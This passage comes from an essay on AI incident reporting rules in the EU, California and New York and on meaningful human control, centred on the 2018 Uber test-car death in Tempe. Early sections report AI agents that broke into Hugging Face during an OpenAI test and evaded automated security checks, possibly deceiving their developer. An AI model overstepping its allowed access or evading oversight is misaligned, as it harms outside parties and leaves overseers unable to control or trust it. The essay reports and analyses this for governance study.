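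The other answer is that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. If that was enough to make the incident reportable, then the duty to report depended on which models OpenAI happened to include in the test. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI did inform the AI Office, so whether it was required to has not been tested.

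Küsters compares AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents involving test flights as well as certified aircraft. The comparison is good because laboratories run their most dangerous tests before release and often switch off safeguards to do so. It makes sense to exempt a failed experiment on a company's own computers, but much less so once the experiment has harmed someone outside the company. The simplest fix would be to make the duty depend on whether outsiders were harmed, whether or not the model is on the market.

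The Commission has acted without waiting for that change. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that by November it had asked both companies how many incidents they had experienced, where these affected the EU and how they had changed their safety practices. These questions are useful, but none is about who approved the restarts.

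### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same definition of a critical safety incident but differ on the deadline for reporting one and on who receives the report. In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York gives developers 72 hours to report to an office within the Department of Financial Services.

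Reports filed under New York's shorter deadline will probably contain less analysis, which is reasonable if the office can ask for more later. California's emergency office is better equipped to respond to immediate danger, whereas a financial regulator has more experience supervising companies over time. Both deadlines matter only once a company recognises what has happened. A 72-hour rule would not have led to earlier reports on the June incidents that OpenAI discovered months later.

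The definition may exclude many events. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of its four categories require actual harm, which at the upper end means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. Illinois has adopted the same definition in SB 315.

Only the fourth category, deception of the developer, could plausibly cover the Hugging Face break-in. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have used deceptive techniques, and that the test wasn't designed to elicit them. They are more doubtful that the incident showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which the law also requires. After they wrote in July, The Next Web reported that METR and Redwood Research had found the agents evading automated security checks at both companies. This finding strengthens the case for deception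 but does less to settle whether the incident showed the required increase in risk.

Even a mandatory report might not reveal much, because the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such reports would probably leave unanswered, including how and when OpenAI meant to restart testing and with what safeguards. They suggest giving agencies power to investigate and allowing more time for full reports on less urgent incidents. Meanwhile, state officials have used older powers. The Next Web reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, weeks after 15 states told the company to preserve documents.

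### Competent overseers, but how many?

Critics often say the EU demands human oversight without ensuring that anyone has the capacity to provide it. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody specifies who the overseer is or how to enforce the requirement. She describes companies that dismissed experienced staff and then hired them back as contractors to supervise the software that had replaced them. Hers is an opinion piece, but the wording of Article 26 supports her main point, because it requires deployers to appoint competent people without specifying how many.

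If the hospital's software ranks 240 patients in a night and a nurse needs two minutes to check each ranking properly, checking them all would take eight hours, an entire shift. If the hospital gives the job to a nurse who is also treating patients, she will check a few rankings and accept the rest. She could still have the competence, training and authority that Article 26 requires, but the article also requires "necessary support", and the hospital's lawyers would have to argue that she had it.

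In the Digital Omnibus, European lawmakers describe AI literacy as crucial to informed decisions about using AI, and they want the Commission and national governments to offer courses and share good practice. But they also weakened the general duty on employers. Companies previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, and now only have to take measures to support its development. Lawmakers considered the stricter duty too burdensome, especially for small firms. They kept the specific training requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems, which is more relevant here.

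Training would help the nurse only partly. In Skitka's experiments it reduced only one of the two kinds of error, and it would not give her another eight hours.

Others put more weight on checks by institutions, which don't depend on one person noticing a mistake. Uuk reports that civil society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers wrote to EU leaders asking for full enforcement of the rules on the most capable models. They also want regulators to have the capacity to verify what companies declare about themselves. For hospitals, the nearest equivalent is the fundamental rights assessment under Article 27. The Commission is consulting on a template for it until 15 January 2027, and some deployers will test it first.

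This addresses the staffing problem better than training alone, because a regulator who reads that one nurse will oversee 240 rankings a night can ask how the nurse will do it. The hospital must notify the authority of the assessment's results, but it doesn't need the authority's approval before switching on the software.

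## The Uber test-car death and the idea of meaningful human control

When Uber tested self-driving cars in Arizona, a 2015 executive order required only that somebody, inside the car or elsewhere, direct its movement if necessary. The state didn't ask how the people watching the cars would stay alert. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, was supposed to take over if the system failed, but she was looking down.

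The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. It looks for causes and does not assign blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is unusually detailed because the car logged its calculations and a camera filmed the operator.

### The last six seconds

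The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. It was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit.

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path across the road |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then vehicle and unknown object by turns | Predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
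| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted the same two things in turn |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |

Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was moving steadily across the road. It also didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

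Uber had designed the system to suppress hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The pause let the software check the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. If the danger remained after that second, the car would brake as hard as its settings allowed, provided this could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would slow gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

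The pause used up the time in which the brakes could still have helped. Going by the recorded speeds, the car was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency, and was moving at 19.3 metres per second. Police found that it could slow at an average of 0.92 g, about 9 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance was therefore

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 9.0} \approx 21 \text{ metres}$$

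Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly. Uber's software couldn't have slowed the car that much, because Uber had limited its braking to 0.71 g and made the force increase gradually.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its own braking active. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and was defending its own product, but Thatcham Research in Britain staged a similar crossing with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided it or slowed significantly.

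### One operator instead of two

Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each of Uber's test cars. One watched the road, and the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, saying that a new tablet had made the recording simpler and that the change let it run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

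The NTSB accepted that the tablet made recording easier. But the remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use it, and nobody else was there to notice a hazard or remind her of her job.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where investigators believe she had put the phone. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react, so the NTSB concluded that Vasquez could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

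Uber had a camera pointed at Vasquez, but supervisors rarely watched operators' recordings, usually only after somebody reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had watched Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

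Checking would have been cheap. If she looked down as often on other shifts, the chance that ten random moments of video would all show her looking elsewhere was

$$0.66^{10} \approx 0.016$$

A supervisor could have checked ten moments of the footage in a couple of minutes. Seeing the driver look down once would prove nothing, but seeing it three or four times would have been a reason to watch the rest.

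Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. The flight-simulator experiments suggest that people watch a machine less carefully when it seldom fails, and the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk. The group had no safety division. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

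### Who answered for the death

Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had once taken part in a safety campaign with Uber, so it passed the question of the company's liability to another county. In March 2019 that county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, WAMC (2019) reported. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain its reasons. Uber did settle with Herzberg's family and close its Arizona testing programme, according to Meyer (2019).

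Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car without a colleague. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

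The two sides also disagreed about what she had been looking at. Her lawyers said the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on another phone on her knee. She had told the NTSB that she was using the tablet, but the records showed no interaction with it at the time. If the lawyers were right, Uber's messages helped distract her, though she still wasn't watching the road.

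### An idea from the weapons debate

Uber had put a human in the car and given her a steering wheel, a brake and instructions to use them. It is harder to say whether the car was under human control, and the most developed approach to that question comes from arguments about autonomous weapons.

Critics of weapons that select and attack targets by themselves made three main objections. Such weapons might be unable to tell soldiers from civilians, it might be wrong in principle to let a machine decide who dies, and it might be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a mistake. Article 36, a campaign group, combined these concerns in a demand for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Many governments and scholars adopted the phrase without agreeing on what it required.

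Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define the concept in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They first argued that a human's presence is not enough. A person may be able to press a button but lack the information to know when, may control one part of a process but not the parts that matter most, or may be unable to react properly in the circumstances.

Their account adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia may see a good reason to go outside and still be unable to go, so the process doesn't respond to reasons. Someone who is being psychologically manipulated may respond to reasons, but those reasons are another person's.

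Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from a single mind to a system of people, machines and rules. They derive two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing, and regard both as necessary.

### Tracking at Tempe

Tracking means that a system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One can test for this by asking what the system would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs. It was actually detecting snow, because most of the wolves had been photographed in it. The software would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf, so it was tracking the wrong thing even when its answers were right.

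In the Tempe crash, the relevant reason was that a car should not hit a person. The system's radar detected something in the road 5.6 seconds before the impact, which gave the system the first fact it needed.

Tracking then began to fail in the software's predictions. Uber had programmed it to predict that pedestrians would cross at crosswalks. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from a person's movement, and only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. A person in the road matters as much 380 feet from a crosswalk as on it, but the software's response depended partly on crosswalk markings, much as the wolf detector's depended on snow.

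The system failed again when it needed to brake. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had detected that Herzberg was in the car's path, though it still classified her as a bicycle. That error no longer mattered, because the car needed to avoid a cyclist too. But the pause and the rule against braking only to reduce the severity of a collision kept the car from responding.

The car responded to a human reason, Uber's wish to avoid false alarms, but that doesn't show it was under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system can be under such control and still serve bad aims. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, and is guilty for that reason. Uber's engineers, by contrast, hadn't decided that a smooth ride was worth a pedestrian's life. They expected the operator to deal with real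 emergencies.

An assessment should therefore cover the car and its operator together. With an attentive operator, they would probably have responded to Herzberg in time. But Uber had made tracking depend on one person's attention over a long, repetitive shift, and it hardly ever checked whether she was paying attention.

### Tracing at Tempe

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses a system to be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. They need not be the person nearest the machine. A drunk driver may be unable to steer at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

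Vasquez fits that example fairly well. She couldn't have stopped the car in the final second, but she had been able to choose whether to start the programme. Her training lasted at least three weeks and covered the system's limitations, the phone ban and the duty to watch the road. The NTSB found that a lack of knowledge about how the system operated was not a factor in the crash.

People who weren't in the car were also responsible. Engineers chose the braking pause. Managers removed the second operator, and they had recordings they could have used to check whether one operator was enough.

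It is less clear that anyone had the complete understanding that tracing requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap that can open between programmers and military commanders, in which no single person both understands a weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for using it. The programmers know the limits but assume that the commanders will take responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

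Uber's arrangement had a similar weakness. Its engineers relied on operators to catch what the software missed, and its managers relied on them to follow the rules. The NTSB doesn't identify anyone who had considered the braking pause, the disabled Volvo system and the evidence of operators using their phones together. On a generous reading, the tracing condition was met, because a manager was in a position to find all this out. But the condition is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, and a manager who could have looked but didn't does little to serve that purpose.

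### A responsibility gap or a crumple zone

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" created by machines that learn from experience. The makers and users of such a machine may be unable to predict or control what it does. It then seems unfair to hold them responsible, but the machine can't be held responsible either.

Tempe is a poor example of such a gap, because the danger was predictable. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road. Uber's software still didn't anticipate them. The braking pause was also deliberate, and it worked as designed. Matthias's argument applies better to the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, although OpenAI's staff had seen warnings there too.

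The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different problem, in which the wrong person gets blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

The criminal outcome at Tempe looks like an example of this, since only the test driver was convicted. But Vasquez wasn't entirely blameless. She had a working brake pedal, enough time to use it and a clear rule against watching television. She didn't control the number of people in the car, the Volvo's emergency braking or the silent one-second pause. It would be fair to hold her responsible for not watching the road and Uber responsible for building a test in which one person's failure to watch could be fatal. Prosecutors charged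 only the driver, and the county attorney's letter didn't explain why they left out the company, so it's impossible to judge whether they had good grounds.

### Four properties to check

Tracking and tracing are abstract, so an engineer may not know what to build from them. In 2023, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four more practical properties that a system under meaningful human control should have. Each can be turned into a question for whoever approves a restart.

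| Property | What happened at Tempe | Question before a restart |
|---|---|---|
| People have specified the situations in which the system may operate, including morally difficult ones | Uber limited speed, roads and weather, but tested among jaywalkers whom the software didn't expect | Which situations can the system not handle, and what keeps it out of them? |
| People and the system have compatible pictures of the task and of each other | The car left the emergency to the operator without alerting her | Does the operator know at each moment what she must do herself? |
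| A person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system | The operator answered for emergencies but had no say over staffing or braking | Could the person who will take the blame prevent the failure? |
| Clear links connect the system's actions to people who know they are responsible | Cameras and logs recorded everything, but managers seldom looked | Who reads the records, and how often? |

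The third property is the most useful against crumple zones, because a company can check it before anyone is hurt. The company can list what it would blame an operator for and compare that list with what she can change. If the two don't match, it can give her more authority, such as the right to refuse a shift without a second operator, or move the responsibility to the manager who decides on staffing.

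### What approval after a death can repair

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor ordered the state to suspend Uber's permission to test there. The company resumed testing on 20 December 2018, after an internal and an external review. At the time of the NTSB's report, it was still testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

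Uber's new software keeps a record of where an object has been even when its classification changes, and it can predict that a pedestrian will cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second pause and let the system brake to make a collision less severe. It changed its radar frequencies so that the Volvo's own emergency braking could stay on, which suggests the earlier conflict between the two systems was solvable.

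Uber simulated the crash with the new software and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Like OpenAI's claim of a day's warning, this result deserves limited weight, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong. Uber also reported that removing the pause did not increase false alarms at 25 mph, but the problem might return at higher speeds.

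Other changes improved tracing. Two people now rode in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber set up a safety department separate from the teams that developed and tested the cars, and any employee could ask for testing to stop.

Before signing off on a restart, the responsible manager has to find out what the system can't do, what it leaves to the operators and whether they are coping with that work. By signing, she accepts that she will answer for the result. If she has really examined the evidence, at least one person now meets the tracing condition, and the repairs she has insisted on make the system respond better to the reasons that matter.

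A thorough approval in December couldn't have put a second operator beside Vasquez in March or made the car brake for Herzberg. Control has to exist while the system is running, so a company can't cite a careful restart as evidence that the system was under control when it did the harm. An investigation may later establish who was responsible, but only by finding a link that already existed.

Approval after one incident still comes before the next, however, so minor incidents deserve careful review. Uber caught 18 operators with a phone, and each case was a chance to ask whether one person could do the job. The company seems to have treated them as 18 cases of individual misconduct. The most valuable review would have been of the decision in autumn 2017 to remove the second operator. A reviewer with authority to block the change could have demanded a month of recordings showing that operators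 stayed attentive alone, and Uber already had the cameras.

### Human oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, has criticised the whole practice of requiring human oversight. He surveyed policies that tell people to oversee government algorithms and found that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask. The requirement then does harm by making a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt and by letting the agency and the vendor blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

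Arizona required less of Uber because its test car had an operator. The governor issued an order on 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before the operator failed to prevent a death. It required a company testing cars with nobody inside to confirm in writing that the cars met federal standards (or had an exemption) and could reach a safe state if the system failed. A company that put a person in the car had to submit nothing. The state didn't verify the statements, so the difference in protection was small.

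Mitchell and colleagues worry that overseers of AI agents lose their skills. They also warn that poor oversight may lead the next version of a system to behave worse, because developers commonly train models on human feedback.

The reply is that meaningful human control was always meant to require more than a person in the driver's seat. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this at the outset, and they want designers to study whether drivers are in practice able and motivated to do what the designers expect of them. Green's remedy is compatible with this. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption.

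This answers Green's criticism of the concept, but the criticism would still apply in full to a law or company rule that demanded "meaningful" control and accepted a job title as proof of it. Sometimes an honest study will also find that no available person can oversee the system. In that case the system shouldn't run, or should run only where its failures do little damage, as with a car limited to a one-mile loop at 25 mph.

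### Whether anyone can audit it

A second complaint is that tracking and tracing are too vague for an auditor to apply. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede part of this. They leave open whose reasons count, which reasons are relevant and how reliably a system must respond, because the answers differ between a hospital robot and a car. Four years after their original account, Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, aimed to remove an ambiguity in the concept and make it easier to put into practice, which suggests that designers still needed help.

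Parts of meaningful human control are fairly easy to test. An auditor could send a dummy across a closed road 100 times, at different places and in different light, and count how often the car brakes. She could examine tracing by asking the manager who approved the test what the car does in the second after it detects an emergency. At Uber in early 2018, the correct answer would have been that the car did not brake during that second.

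If the car brakes for 97 dummies out of 100, the auditor can report the number, but the tracking condition doesn't determine whether 97 is enough. Passengers may want fewer false alarms, while pedestrians may want more caution. Someone has to choose between those interests, and an audit can at most require a written record of the choice and who made it. Ordinary safety standards share this limitation, since no formula determines how many deaths a speed limit should allow.

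### Accountability without a person in every loop

Financial regulators have raised a more practical doubt about keeping a human in the loop. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, thought it more important to retain overall accountability.

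There is a good case for this. If a bank's software checks a million payments a day, having a person approve each one would be a formality, while a senior manager who must answer for the whole system has a reason to make it work. Writers on autonomous weapons have had much the same argument. Peter Asaro argued that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda replied that commanders keep enough control if they follow proper procedures when they decide to deploy a weapon, even if nobody supervises the attack itself.

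Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a position between the two. They agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance and in advance. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a commander may be formally responsible for a weapon that is too complicated for her to assess. Similarly, a bank executive who answers for a system she doesn't understand and can't change is a crumple zone, because she takes the blame for failures she couldn't control.

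Making one person accountable for the whole system can therefore replace having a person in each loop only if the accountable person can set the system's limits, see how it is performing and stop it. This also works better when the harm can be reversed. A bank can often reverse a wrong payment the next day, so an executive who reviews samples and corrects the system may be enough. A car can kill somebody in less than six seconds, which is too fast for an executive at head office to intervene. After the crash Uber strengthened both kinds of control by appointing a new head of safety for the programme and putting two people in the front seats.
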